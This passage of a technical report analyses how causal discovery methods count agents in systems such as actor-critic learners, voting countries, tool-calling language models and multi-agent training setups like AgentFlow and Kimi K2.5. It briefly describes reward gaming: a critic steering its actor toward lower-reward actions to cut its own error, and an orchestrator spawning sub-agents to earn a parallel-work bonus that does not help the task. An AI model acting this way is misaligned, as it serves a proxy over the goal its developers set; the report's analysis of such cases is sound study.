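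First mover rationality makes the writer and the reader act as one agent, but it stops the actor and the critic from acting as an agent that pursues reward. If a reward of 1 arrives with probability p and the critic predicts p, its expected squared error is p(1 − p). In the original set-up, this is 0.16 for action 0 and 0.21 for action 1. A critic that takes the actor's response into account therefore has a lower error if the actor picks action 0. It can make the actor do so by scoring action 0 correctly at 0.2 and action 1 below 0.2. The pair then earns 0.2 on average instead of 0.7. (This calculation, too, is the author's.)

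An auditor therefore can't tell from the graph and the payoffs alone whether a group will act as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues expect the way agents reason to matter particularly for AI systems, which may interact with copies of themselves or have access to each other's parameters. Their framework accepts other kinds of reasoning, including approximate best responses. But it compares only the solutions at which a system could settle, so it does not describe how some algorithms for training several agents together cycle through strategies and never settle.

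The result also depends on which interventions the modeller translates. Jørgensen and colleagues place no general restriction on this choice, because they think any restriction has to come from the context. Suppose a modeller considers only payoff tables that reward each pick separately, for example by paying 1 for every component that uses format 1. Neither component's best pick then depends on the other's, so the pair passes the test even under best response (the author's own example). A claim that a group is a collective agent is incomplete unless it specifies the changes under which the group keeps acting as one.

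### Countries as agents

Few real groups will match a simpler model exactly. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore also measure how closely such a model fits, in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the total for all five. The values of a, b and d vary between citizens. Citizens thus benefit from some pollution at home but suffer from the total. Each intervention lowers the citizens' values of a by different amounts, as a tax or a campaign might.

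In the detailed model, every citizen is a player, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium among all 1,000. In the simple model, the only players are the five countries, each with a utility of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². A country that maximises this utility chooses

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q.

Only two ratios matter for each country, its appetite for pollution (A/B) and its sensitivity to the total (D/B). Jørgensen and colleagues assume that the interventions change only the appetites. They use 1,000 sample interventions to train a neural network to translate the 1,000 changes in citizens' preferences into five appetites, then test it on 500 interventions not used in training.

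The table compares three ways of voting. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism (VCG), citizens report their utilities, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses the level that maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities. Under median voting, the country adopts the median vote. Under random dictator, a randomly chosen citizen decides. The baseline ignores the intervention and predicts the outcome for unchanged preferences, averaged over the draws for random dictator. The errors are average absolute errors in pollution, summed over the five countries.

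| Voting method | Error of the baseline | Error of the model with countries as agents | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% smaller |
| Median voting | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% smaller |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9% larger |

For scale, the author estimates from the published ranges that total pollution before any intervention is about 8.3 if every citizen has average values of a, b and d.

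The VCG result is mainly a check on the training. When a country maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities, that sum has the same form as a single agent's utility, so the simple model is exact by construction. The error of 0.062 therefore comes from the network's imperfect learning. Under median voting, the simple model is not guaranteed to be exact, but it still removes most of the baseline's error. The median-voting result is more informative because the experimenters did not know in advance that a one-agent description of each country would fit.

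But a small error is weak evidence that the countries behave as agents. (The argument is the author's own.) Whatever pollution levels the citizens' votes produce, one can make them an equilibrium of the simple model by setting each country's appetite to

A/B = 2(q + (D/B)Q).

The network receives the changes to all 1,000 citizens and can output any five appetites. If a country polluted more whenever its citizens wanted less, the network could learn to fit it by giving that country a larger appetite. Almost any voting method with predictable outcomes could therefore do well on this test.

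A stricter test would let each country's appetite depend only on changes to its own citizens. The model would then have to use the country's sensitivity D/B to predict how it reacts to other countries. VCG would still pass exactly, because the country's appetite comes only from its own citizens' utilities. It is not known whether median voting would pass.

Under random dictator, once each country has drawn its dictator, it acts exactly as an agent with the dictator's utility. The network omits the draw, so it can't predict what the dictators will choose. This explains the poor result more simply than a lack of agency would. If the model included the draw, treating the countries as agents would be exact, as the author also observes. The simulation thus shows that the outcome is hard to predict from the citizens' preferences alone, but it doesn't test whether each country pursues a consistent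 goal.

Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and put simplicity ahead of realism. They think such models could be useful in practice when the detailed system is a black box or its equilibria take too long to compute. Researchers could also use a model with countries as agents to answer questions that are hard to express in terms of individual voters, such as how one country would react to another's policy.

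### Philosophical accounts of group agency

Philosophers often require more of a group agent than predictable behaviour. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit set out general requirements for agency and argue that groups can meet them. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they have in mind institutions such as companies, governments, trade unions and churches. As List states the requirements in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both.

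According to List, if people can successfully interpret something as an agent, that is evidence that it is one, but being an agent means meeting these conditions. Jørgensen and colleagues ask only whether treating a group as an agent predicts its behaviour. They don't claim that this covers everything philosophers mean by agency.

The actor-critic arguably satisfies both accounts (the comparison is the author's own). The critic's scores represent how much reward each action will bring, and the actor's tendency to choose the action with the highest score functions as a desire. The collective agent's beliefs are therefore in the critic, which the coarse graph leaves out. The writer and the reader are harder to describe as one agent. They behave like one as first movers, but each has its own expectations about the other, and nothing in the system represents the pair's aims or beliefs.

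List would probably call their behaviour joint action, which he distinguishes from group agency. He argues that when workers strike or villagers build something together, the individuals remain the agents, even if they share intentions and produce a joint result. He accepts, at least provisionally, that a group is an agent when explaining its behaviour requires treating it as an agent. This is a higher standard than accurate prediction. The one-agent model of the actor-critic is accurate, but it is not needed to explain the system's behaviour, because the two-agent model explains it in more detail.

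List and Pettit also emphasise that a group's attitudes can differ from its members'. In this report's own example, a committee of three will release a program only if it is fast, safe and cheap. Each member thinks it fails on a different point.

| | Fast? | Safe? | Cheap? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | no | yes | yes | no |
| Second member | yes | no | yes | no |
| Third member | yes | yes | no | no |
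| Majority on each point | yes | yes | yes | |

If the committee votes on each point and follows its own rule, it releases the program, even though every member opposes the release. List cites proofs that a group often cannot be rational if its view on each question depends only on its members' views on that question. In extreme cases, no member shares the group's view. A mechanised abstraction can represent such a committee, because the value mapping can be any function of the members' votes and no member has to share the group's goal.

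In *Explaining collective agency*, Corver (2025) objects to treating groups as black boxes, arguing that the main evidence for what a group believes or wants should be what its members believe and want when they take part in its internal processes. The example of the writer and the reader gives this some support. An observer who has only seen both of them use format 1 can't tell whether they are first movers or best responders that happened to start there, but knowing how each one reasons would show which they are.

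An experimenter could sometimes find out whether the pair is acting as a single agent, without examining its internals, by swapping the rewards so that matching on format 0 earns a reward of 2 and matching on format 1 earns 1. First movers then switch to format 0, but best responders may stay at format 1, since neither gains by switching alone. If the pair stays, the observer can conclude that it is not acting as a single agent, but a switch is inconclusive because two best responders may also have moved to format 0.

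## Does the count depend on which variables and which training process are included?

A modeller has to choose a system's variables before anyone can test it for agents. Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer to show how much this choice matters. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the readings are either correct or not. The designer would draw a different blueprint if the factory interpreted blueprints by a different convention, or if people measured temperature on a different scale. The labels from the discovery method depend on which of the three variables are in the graph:

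| Variables in the graph | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

Leaving out the blueprint changes the meaning of the thermometer's mechanism node. In the full graph, the node represents how the factory turns a blueprint into a thermometer, but without the blueprint it represents what kind of thermometer the factory produces, which does depend on the temperature scale. Leaving out correctness makes a particular kind of thermometer look like the designer's final goal. Kenton and colleagues consider all these labels reasonable in context. They say the method generally labels the children of an omitted decision as decisions and the parents of an omitted utility as utilities.

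### Leaving out a component

All three thermometer graphs contain one agent, but omissions can change the count in other cases. (The examples here are the author's own.) Suppose the writer and the reader each request a format, and a fixed script picks one of the two requests at random and uses that format for the whole job. Each component has its own account, which pays 1 for format 1 and nothing for format 0. If the experimenter reverses the payments for either component, only that component changes its request, so the method finds two agents.

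Suppose the graph omits the two requests and includes only the job's format and the two accounts. Reversing either the writer's payments or the reader's lowers the probability of format 1 from 1 to 1/2. This effect disappears if neither account depends on the format, so terminal edges run from both accounts' mechanisms to the format's mechanism. The method now finds one agent with two goals. The agent's only decision is the script's output, even though the script is the one component that never adapts.

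With the payoff left out of the original example, the method instead finds no agents. The writer and the reader still respond to each other's rules, but their picks no longer affect anything in the graph, so the responses fail the purpose test.

### Including the process that made a component

The modeller also has to decide whether to include the process that created a component. Kenton and colleagues consider a heater altered to cool the room. An existing thermostat does not adapt to this change, so by their definition it is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a frozen reinforcement-learning policy does not adapt when its actions start to have different effects. Retraining would produce a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent,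 while the policy alone generally does not.

Kenton and colleagues think a model meant to detect goal-directed behaviour should often include the process that created the agent, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from that process. Everitt applied the same reasoning to evolution in the discussion of their summary. He saw a human spinal reflex as reflecting a decision by evolution, because evolution would have produced different reflexes in a different environment. He distinguished this inherited agency from that of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify as proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

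The difference is partly in the speed of adaptation. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues compare a person who puts on a coat in the cold with a species that evolves warmer fur over many generations. They suggest measuring this speed by intervening on mechanisms at different timescales.

The number of agents can also depend on the timescale. Suppose the writer and the reader are frozen policies with separate accounts (again the author's own example). Over an afternoon neither adapts, so there are no agents. Over a period that includes retraining, there are two agents if each policy has its own training run with its own account as the reward, but only one if a single run trains both policies to maximise the total. An engineer predicting this week's behaviour can leave out retraining that will happen next month, but a safety researcher who wants to know what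 the policies were shaped to achieve has to include retraining.

### Folding repeated rounds into one graph

When the graph includes training, the experimenter must represent many rounds of learning with one set of mechanism nodes. The bandit derivation from Kenton and colleagues does this, as a numerical version shows (the numbers and the learner's rule are this report's own).

A learner chooses between two options in each of two rounds. Option 0 pays 1 with probability r₀, and option 1 pays 1 with probability r₁. In round 1, the learner picks at random. In round 2, it repeats its pick if it received a reward and switches if it didn't. The modeller then builds the graph in three steps:

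1. Draw both rounds, with arrows from the round-1 pick and reward to the round-2 policy. Algorithm 1 would reject this graph, because it has arrows from ordinary variables to a mechanism node.
2. Sum out the round-1 pick and reward. The probability of picking option 1 in round 2 is then ½r₁ + ½(1 − r₀), or ½ + ½(r₁ − r₀), so the policy depends directly on how the rewards work.
3. Merge each round-1 mechanism with its round-2 counterpart. To measure the merged policy, the experimenter observes round 2 over many runs. To set a merged mechanism, the experimenter sets it in both rounds.

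If r₀ is 0.2 and r₁ is 0.7, the learner picks option 1 in 75% of second rounds. Swapping the two probabilities reduces this to 25%, so an edge runs from the reward mechanism to the policy. The reward has no children, so the edge passes the own-sake test. In the purpose test, the experimenter sets r₀ equal to r₁, which makes the reward independent of the pick. The learner then picks option 1 half the time, whatever the reward rate. The edge is therefore terminal, and the method finds one agent.

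Merging the rounds assumes that the same agent chooses in both. Suppose an engineer replaced the learner after round 1 with another that read the first learner's log and followed the same rule. The merged graph would be the same, even though two learners had made the picks.

### Language models that adapt to a prompt

A deployed language model can respond to a change described in its prompt even though its weights stay fixed. Suppose the writer is such a model and its prompt gives the payoff table and the reader's usual format. If an engineer reverses the table and updates the prompt, the writer may switch formats. Whether this makes it an agent depends on how the modeller treats the prompt.

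One option is to treat the prompt as an observation. The writer's decision rule is then the whole function from possible prompts to picks, so a new prompt does not change it. This fits *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which describes a language model in use as a fixed map from its context to probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Acting and receiving the results changes the model's context but not the map.

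To draw the graph this way, the modeller adds an ordinary variable for the table in force that day and includes its value in the prompt. A change of mechanism then has to be something not shown in the prompt, such as payments opposite to those in the table. The frozen writer gets no information about this change, so it keeps the same rule and is not an agent. Its training process could still be an agent, because retraining under the new payments would teach the model to do the opposite of what its prompt suggests.

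We can instead leave the prompt out of the graph and treat it as part of the writer's mechanism. The decision rule is then the probability of each pick under the current prompt, and the experimenter uses the prompt to tell the writer about a pre-policy change. Kenton and colleagues point out that people are easy to inform this way, in ordinary language. If the writer responds to the new table, and stops responding once the experimenter tells it in the prompt that its pick doesn't affect the payoff, the edge is terminal and the deployed model is an agent.

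Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found a mathematical result that partly supports this second treatment. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, an attention layer combines information from the context and passes it to a feed-forward network. Let W be the first weight matrix of that network, a the attention layer's output without the prompt, and δ the change that the prompt makes to this output. Removing the prompt and adding the matrix

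ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

to W leaves the result unchanged, because (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ). The prompt thus has the same effect as a small edit to the weights.

However, the edit depends on which token the model is processing. In an invented example, W is (2, 3) and the prompt changes the attention output for one token from (1, 0) to (1, 1). This raises the result from 2 to 5, as would changing the weights to (5, 3) without the prompt. For another token, the prompt changes the attention output from (0, 1) to (1, 1), so the result is again 5. Without the prompt, the weights (5, 3) give this token only 3, whereas (2, 5) works. One prompt therefore does not generally correspond to one new set of weights, although Dherin and colleagues also look for a single edit that approximates its effect. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to different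 token positions. The hardware never computes these edits, but both descriptions give the same output, so the mathematics provides no reason to prefer either one.

A comparison with bandit algorithms better supports treating the prompt as part of the mechanism (the argument is the author's own). A bandit algorithm's code is also fixed, and after the same history it always makes the same choice or draws from the same distribution. It counts as an agent only because the modeller sums out that history instead of treating it as an observation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes language models that learn in a similar way, from a record of their actions and rewards that builds up in their context. Fixed weights are therefore not a sufficient reason to deny that such a model is an agent while calling the bandit one.

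One possible reason is how long the learning lasts. Amayuelas and colleagues write about curiosity, not agency in general, but they require improvements to outlast the context that produced them, and propose testing this by clearing the context and checking whether the model's predictions remain accurate. A writer that adapts only through its prompt would fail this test, while a bandit would normally store its results. If the modeller counts the writer as an agent, it may be one only until the session ends.

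If the prompt is treated as part of the mechanism, the result also becomes sensitive to how the experimenter describes a change. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), two Gemini models performed as well as the task allowed when the prompt spelled out an environment's structure, but models had more difficulty when they had to infer such a structure from examples and then use it. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, notes that language models may also adapt for arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of a prompt. An experimenter should therefore reword the prompt without changing the payoffs. If the writer still switches formats, its response to a new table may have nothing to do with the payoffs.

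The table shows how these choices affect the count when the writer and the reader are two copies of one frozen model with separate accounts. Each copy's prompt contains that copy's payoff table, and each copy picks what is best for its own account (the author's own working).

| How the modeller draws the system | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Prompts are observations, no retraining | 0 |
| Prompts are part of the mechanisms, graph shows both accounts | 2 |
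| Prompts are part of the mechanisms, graph shows only the total | 1 |

In the last row, the experimenter changes how the total depends on the picks by changing both tables together and updating both prompts. Both copies respond, and the grouping rule joins them.

### Can anyone set a mechanism?

All these counts assume that the experimenter can set mechanisms. Carey pointed out that an action cannot influence the policy that produced it. Only a representation of the action's effects can do that, and he asked how accurate the representation has to be. If an engineer changes the prompt but not the table, the prompted writer still switches formats, so the experiment measures its response to a description of the payoffs. This is evidence about its response to the payoffs themselves only if a reliable process keeps the prompt up to date.

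A more basic objection is that the modeller might have made up a mechanism if it can be observed only through the variable it governs and nobody can set it. An engineer can edit a payoff table but has no comparable way to edit what a person enjoys. Kenton and colleagues themselves advise using only variables and mechanisms that the modeller knows how to measure and set. Following this advice makes the experiments meaningful, but it rules out many systems that include people.

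Repeating the rounds answers the objection in some cases, because the experimenter can make the same change in every round and wait for the system to settle. This doesn't work for decisions made only once. It also fails when an event can change a policy within a round, for example when a person reads surprising news or a language model reads an error message. An arrow then runs from an ordinary variable to a mechanism node, and Algorithm 1 stops. The modeller can divide the process into shorter rounds or treat the message as an observation, but must then choose again between the two treatments of a prompt.

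### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that such choices are unavoidable. They hold that a system has agency only relative to a frame, which consists of four commitments:

- a boundary between the agent and its surroundings;
- a reference, such as a set of causal variables, for judging whether the system is the source of its actions;
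- a principle for distinguishing meaningful goals from trivial ones;
- a standard for which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

The boundary is open to choice. For a learning algorithm that runs on a neural network, it could enclose the whole network or only the last few layers. For the second commitment, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, who say that their method is relative to a choice of variables. Goals are also open to choice. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, unless some principle excludes such goals. The fourth commitment covers the dispute about prompts, since a policy that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive by one standard and fixed by another. The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work.

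Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) similarly argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. In one example, two mice look for the same cheese, and the modeller must assume either that they cooperate or that they compete before calculating anything. They add that the calculations become intractable when agents influence one another, but a quantity that is hard to compute can still have a definite value.

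A defender of the method can reply that dependence on a frame is harmless if the modeller states the frame. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a graph that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, which is consistent with his still being able to walk around his garden. Speed also depends on a frame, so a passenger can be at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track. But physicists have a formula for converting one speed into the other, and there is no general formula for converting the number of agents in one graph into the number in another. A mechanised abstraction provides such a link only for some pairs of models.

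Two tests, both the author's own, apply the reply to engineers who disagree about the number of agents. One engineer records both accounts and finds two agents, while the other records only the total and finds one. Once they state their variables, they can accept each other's experimental results, but they may still disagree about behaviour. Suppose the pair is at format 0. An engineer who believes in a single agent that can compare all pairs of picks expects the pair to move to format 1, while one who believes in two agents allows that it may stay. Both graphs include the picks, so the engineers can check. If the pair stays, the one-agent prediction is wrong in both graphs.

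In the second test, both engineers use the original example, with the same two picks, single payoff and mechanisms. The method finds one agent whichever engineer applies it, but one engineer insists that there are two owners. Stating the variables cannot resolve this disagreement, because both engineers use the same ones. A frame in Abel and colleagues' sense also includes a boundary, but saying that one engineer draws it around the pair and the other around each component only restates the disagreement.

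Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame but suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible criterion. Jørgensen and colleagues use prediction as their criterion and don't assume one correct level of description. They mention the view that individual minds consist of smaller agents, in which case no level would be privileged. By this standard, the engineers can draw the boundary wherever they like, but if they draw it around the pair, they must accept the prediction that the writer and the reader will change formats together whenever that yields higher utility.

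## Is a model that calls tools one agent or several?

A language model that calls a tool receives a request, sends the tool a query, reads the output and writes an answer. A modeller can draw this with five variables: the request, the model's call, the tool's output, the model's answer and task success. The call depends on the request, the output depends on the call, and the answer depends on all three. Success depends on the request and the answer. (Throughout this section, applying the discovery method to such systems is the author's own work, and so are the numerical examples unless the text names a source.)

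A model with frozen weights generally doesn't adapt, so the experimenter includes its training in the graph. If developers train the model by reinforcement learning, with task success as the reward, a change of mechanism has to last for a whole training run. The experimenter measures the decision rule at the end of the run.

Suppose the requests are sums and the tool is a calculator. To test the call, the experimenter replaces the model's answering step with a script that repeats whatever the calculator returns. The model learns to send the right sum if correct answers are rewarded, and a wrong one if wrong answers are. An edge therefore runs from the mechanism of task success to the rule for calls. Success has no children, so the edge passes the own-sake test. If the calculator and the script both ignore the call, the model has no reason to change its calls, so the edge also passes the purpose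 test and is terminal. The experimenter can test the answer in the same way, using a script to make the calls, and gets the same result. The method therefore labels the call and the answer as decisions of one agent whose utility is task success.

### Four kinds of tool

The calculator follows the same rule whatever the experimenter rewards. Its output is a chance node, and the model is the only agent.

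A search service may adapt to something other than task success. Suppose its operator tunes the ranking of results to earn more from advertisements. If the graph includes this revenue, a terminal edge runs from the revenue mechanism to the ranking rule. No terminal edge connects the service to task success, so the service gets its own colour and the method finds two agents. If the graph omits the revenue, the service's output becomes a chance node and the method finds only one agent.

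Omitting the operator's measure can also make Algorithm 2 treat two agents as one. Suppose the operator earns money whenever the model's answer cites a page, and the graph leaves these earnings out. The ranking rule then responds to the answering rule, because the operator earns more when the service shows the kind of page that the model tends to cite. This response continues if success no longer depends on the answer, but stops if the answer no longer depends on the search results. The edge from the answering rule to the ranking rule is therefore terminal, so Algorithm 2 labels the answer a utility as well as a decision, and colours the service and the model as one agent. If the earnings are added to the graph, the algorithm identifies two agents again.

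If the tool is a second language model trained for the same task success as the first, terminal edges run from the success mechanism to the rules for the call, the output and the answer, so the method colours everything as one agent. If the call can use format 0 or format 1 and the second model has to expect the format used, the two models are in the same situation as the writer and the reader.

If the second model has frozen weights, its rule stays the same during the first model's training, so its output is a chance node, like the calculator's, however sophisticated the second model is.

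| Tool | What the tool's rule responds to | Label of its output | Agents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calculator | nothing | chance | 1 |
| Search service, with its revenue in the graph | the operator's revenue | decision | 2 |
| Second model trained for task success | task success | decision | 1 |
| Second model with frozen weights | nothing | chance | 1 |

A count of one can mean either that the first model is the only agent or that two models are grouped as one agent. The first meaning applies when the model calls a calculator or a frozen model, since neither is an agent. The second applies when it calls a trained second model, which adapts for the sake of task success and which the grouping rule merges with the first.

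Three interventions would tell the tools apart. In each, the experimenter has to keep the calls the same when comparing the tool's responses, because even a calculator returns different results if the model sends it different calculations.

| Intervention | Tool that responds differently to the same calls |
|---|---|
| Reward wrong answers instead of right ones throughout training | only the second model in training |
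| Change what earns the operator money | only the search service |
| Add a note to each call stating that wrong answers are now wanted | possibly either second model |

Of these, only the note could distinguish a frozen model from a calculator. A response to the note counts as a changed decision rule if the modeller treats prompts as part of the mechanism, but not if the modeller treats them as observations.

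### Systems that train one component

*In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentFlow, a system with four modules. A planner sets a sub-goal and picks a tool, an executor runs the tool, and a verifier checks whether the results so far are enough to solve the task. When they are, or when the turns run out, a generator writes the final answer. All four modules start as copies of the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but training changes only the planner's weights. Another language model judges whether the final answer is correct, and that result is the reward for every planner turn.

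Li and colleagues compared four planners while keeping the other modules fixed. The accuracies are averages over six benchmarks.

| Planner | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, frozen | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o, a much larger model, frozen | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained to imitate GPT-4o's planning | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained by reinforcement learning in the running system | 55.7% |

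In a graph of the version with reinforcement learning, the planner's choices are decisions and correctness is the utility. The executor, verifier and generator are chance nodes. The final answer was a decision in the five-variable graph, but here it is a chance node because a frozen module writes it. The method finds one agent, although an engineer might describe AgentFlow as a team of four.

The method gives a different result for the planner trained by imitation. That planner's rule depends on the recorded examples, so training would produce the same planner if somebody changed which answers count as correct but kept the recordings. No terminal edge would run from correctness to the planner's rule, and the method would find no agent. The two versions have the same modules, wiring and starting weights, and differ only in how the developers train the planner.

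The published comparison shows that the planner's rule changes when training rewards correct answers. The discovery method needs a more direct test, which would train another planner with a different definition of success. Li and colleagues also report that, on a medical benchmark, training cut the share of calls that went to Google Search from 66.2% to 10.9% and raised the share that went to Wikipedia from zero to 59.8%. On a benchmark of broad factual questions, training increased the use of Google Search instead. The trained planner therefore takes the request into account, but a single fixed decision rule can do that, so the pattern is not evidence that the planner adapts to a new mechanism.

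Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 applies similar training on a larger scale. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes an orchestrator that learns to create up to 100 sub-agents and coordinate up to 1,500 steps. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu et al., 2026) reports that the developers froze the sub-agents because it was unclear which component deserved credit for a shared result, and because training them all together was unstable. The survey describes a frozen phase followed by a joint one. If so, the sub-agents' outputs are chance nodes in a graph of the frozen phase and decisions in a graph of the joint phase.

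The orchestrator's reward also includes terms for parallel work and for finishing, and the developers gradually changed the weights of these terms during training. While the term for parallel work has nonzero weight, it is a separate utility, so an orchestrator that creates many sub-agents may do so to earn that reward, even where the sub-agents don't help with the task.

### Two models with separate rewards

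*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trains two separate models, which run on separate servers. The main agent plans, delegates subtasks and writes the answer, while the sub-agent carries out the subtasks with search and browsing tools. The main agent's reward depends on the format and correctness of its answer. The sub-agent's reward combines the format of its own output, the correctness of the main agent's answer, and a language model's grade for the subtask. On three benchmarks, the trained pair consistently outperformed both a single trained agent and a main agent with frozen sub-agents.

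The number of agents the method finds depends on how the modeller records these rewards. If the graph has one node for correctness and one for the grade, the correctness mechanism has terminal edges to the rules of both models, so the grouping rule merges the two models into one agent. If each model's reward has its own node, each model responds directly only to its own reward, so the method finds two agents.

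The second graph is possible because an experimenter can change the rewards separately. The main agent's server writes its rewards to a shared database, and the sub-agent's server reads them from there. If the experimenter reversed the correctness scores after the sub-agent's server had read them, this would change what the sub-agent learns without directly affecting the main agent's training. A single agent that valued both rewards would respond to such a change by adapting every decision that affected the altered reward.

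The smaller graph also contains some evidence of this difference. The main agent's calls affect the grade because they determine what the sub-agent works on. If one agent made all the decisions, its calls would respond to a change in how the grade is calculated. The main agent's calls do not respond to that change as long as the sub-agent's rule is fixed. The experiments would reveal this missing edge, but the grouping rule does not use it.

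Merging the two models can lead to a wrong prediction. Suppose the sub-agent can write a long report or a short one. The long report gets a grade of 1 and leads to a correct answer 60% of the time. The short report gets a grade of 0.5 and leads to a correct answer 80% of the time. The main agent's reward is 1 for a correct answer, and the sub-agent's reward weights correctness and the grade equally.

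| Report | Main agent's expected reward | Sub-agent's expected reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Short | 0.80 | 0.65 | 1.45 |

The sub-agent learns to write long reports, whereas a single agent that valued both rewards would write short ones.

If the modeller records only correctness, sufficient recall can sometimes still distinguish the models. Suppose the sub-agent sees the call but not the original request, and finds information that the main agent lacks. The best way to interpret a call then depends on how the main agent words its calls, and the best wording depends on how the sub-agent interprets them. Similarly, the best way to write a report depends on how the main agent will use it, and the best use depends on how the sub-agent writes reports. The sub-agent's rule and the rule for calls therefore form one circle of dependence, and the sub-agent's rule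 and the rule for answers form another.

The rules for the call and the answer don't form a cycle, because the main agent remembers the request and its call when it answers. The only way to split the three decisions into two groups with no cycle inside either is to give the main agent the call and the answer, and the sub-agent the report. This is the correct division. But if the main agent forwards the whole request, the cycle between the call and the report disappears, and the call could belong to either group. In Hong and colleagues' system, the main agent sends a description of the subtask and, optionally, some context, so the grouping could depend on what the context contains.

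### Several roles trained on one reward

Many systems give every component the same reward. In *NeuroMAS* (2026), each node of a network of language models has its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights on top of a frozen model that all the nodes share. Training uses one final reward for all the adapters. Every node's decision rule therefore responds to the same utility, so the network counts as one agent under the method, however many nodes it has. The shared model doesn't affect this result because it stays fixed during training.

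Zeng and colleagues studied how much sharing the trainable weights matters. They trained three workflows on mathematics and code, with language models of three sizes, using either a single policy for all the roles or a separate adapter for each type of role. In both versions, every role's reward was the outcome of the whole workflow, so the grouping rule would merge the roles.

The workflow that gained most from separate policies has a generator, which writes solutions, and an evaluator, which can send them back for revision. On mathematics problems with the middle-sized model, training raised the workflow's accuracy from 28.7% to 57.6%, compared with 49.9% for a single model trained alone and allowed one response. The evaluator learned to send back attempts that had hit the length limit. The generator learned to finish its first attempt mainly when it was likely to be correct, and to complete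 the others on the next turn. These strategies fit together because leaving attempts unfinished would lower accuracy if the evaluator accepted them.

A fixed rule that sent back every unfinished attempt did about as well as the trained evaluator with the two larger models, though not with the smallest. Replacing the evaluator with this rule would change the verdict from a decision node to a chance node, with almost no effect on the larger models' accuracy. The node's label depends on whether the component adapts, not on how much its adaptation contributes. The results come from models of at most 4 billion parameters, and Zeng and colleagues trained each configuration only once.

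Sharing weights also linked roles in ways that had nothing to do with the task. Evaluators and other roles that settle the outcome tend to write much shorter outputs than the roles that solve problems. The usual averaging over tokens gave these short outputs a disproportionate influence on the shared weights, and the problem-solving roles learned slowly. Reweighting the outputs made a shared policy learn as fast as separate policies and reach as high a peak. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a searcher and a generator, in which a shared policy was slightly better at first but separate policies overtook it as the roles specialised.

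*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) uses one 120-billion-parameter model for up to nine roles. A chief executive plans the work and hires up to eight specialists, who communicate through a message board and shared files. All of them are instances with the same weights and differ only in their context, such as the role description that the chief executive writes for each specialist. The organisation earns one collective reward, and training applies the resulting signal equally to every token from every instance.

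With eight specialists, the trained model scored 39.0% on a set of advanced mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for a single instance. But when Zarov and colleagues let a single instance produce as many tokens as the organisation, it achieved about four fifths of the organisation's average gain across benchmarks. The organisation's main advantage was speed, since it reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time. Better scores with nine instances are therefore weak evidence that there are nine agents.

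### One decision rule for several decisions

The published discovery method does not cover shared weights, because it requires a separate mechanism node for each variable. If the writer and the reader are instances of one network, the network's weights are the single mechanism behind both picks. The call and the answer in the five-variable graph also share one mechanism, so the experimenter had to replace one of them with a script to test the other.

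An engineer might ignore this and draw a separate mechanism node for each pick. To test whether the writer responds to the payoff table, the experimenter has to hold the reader's rule fixed. If they do this by freezing the network, the writer's rule can't change either, so no edge appears from the payoff table to the writer. The test of the reader fails in the same way. The experimenter finds edges between the two rules, because setting one also sets the other, but these edges fail the purpose test because they remain even if the picks affect nothing. The method then finds no agents, although training adapts the network to the payoff.

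Replacing one role with a script avoids this problem. The experimenter can also draw one node for the shared rule, with an arrow to each pick, and change the purpose test so that it cuts both picks off from their effects. The method then finds one agent, but it would find one for any network that adapts to a reward, because two decisions with the same mechanism node can't have different colours.

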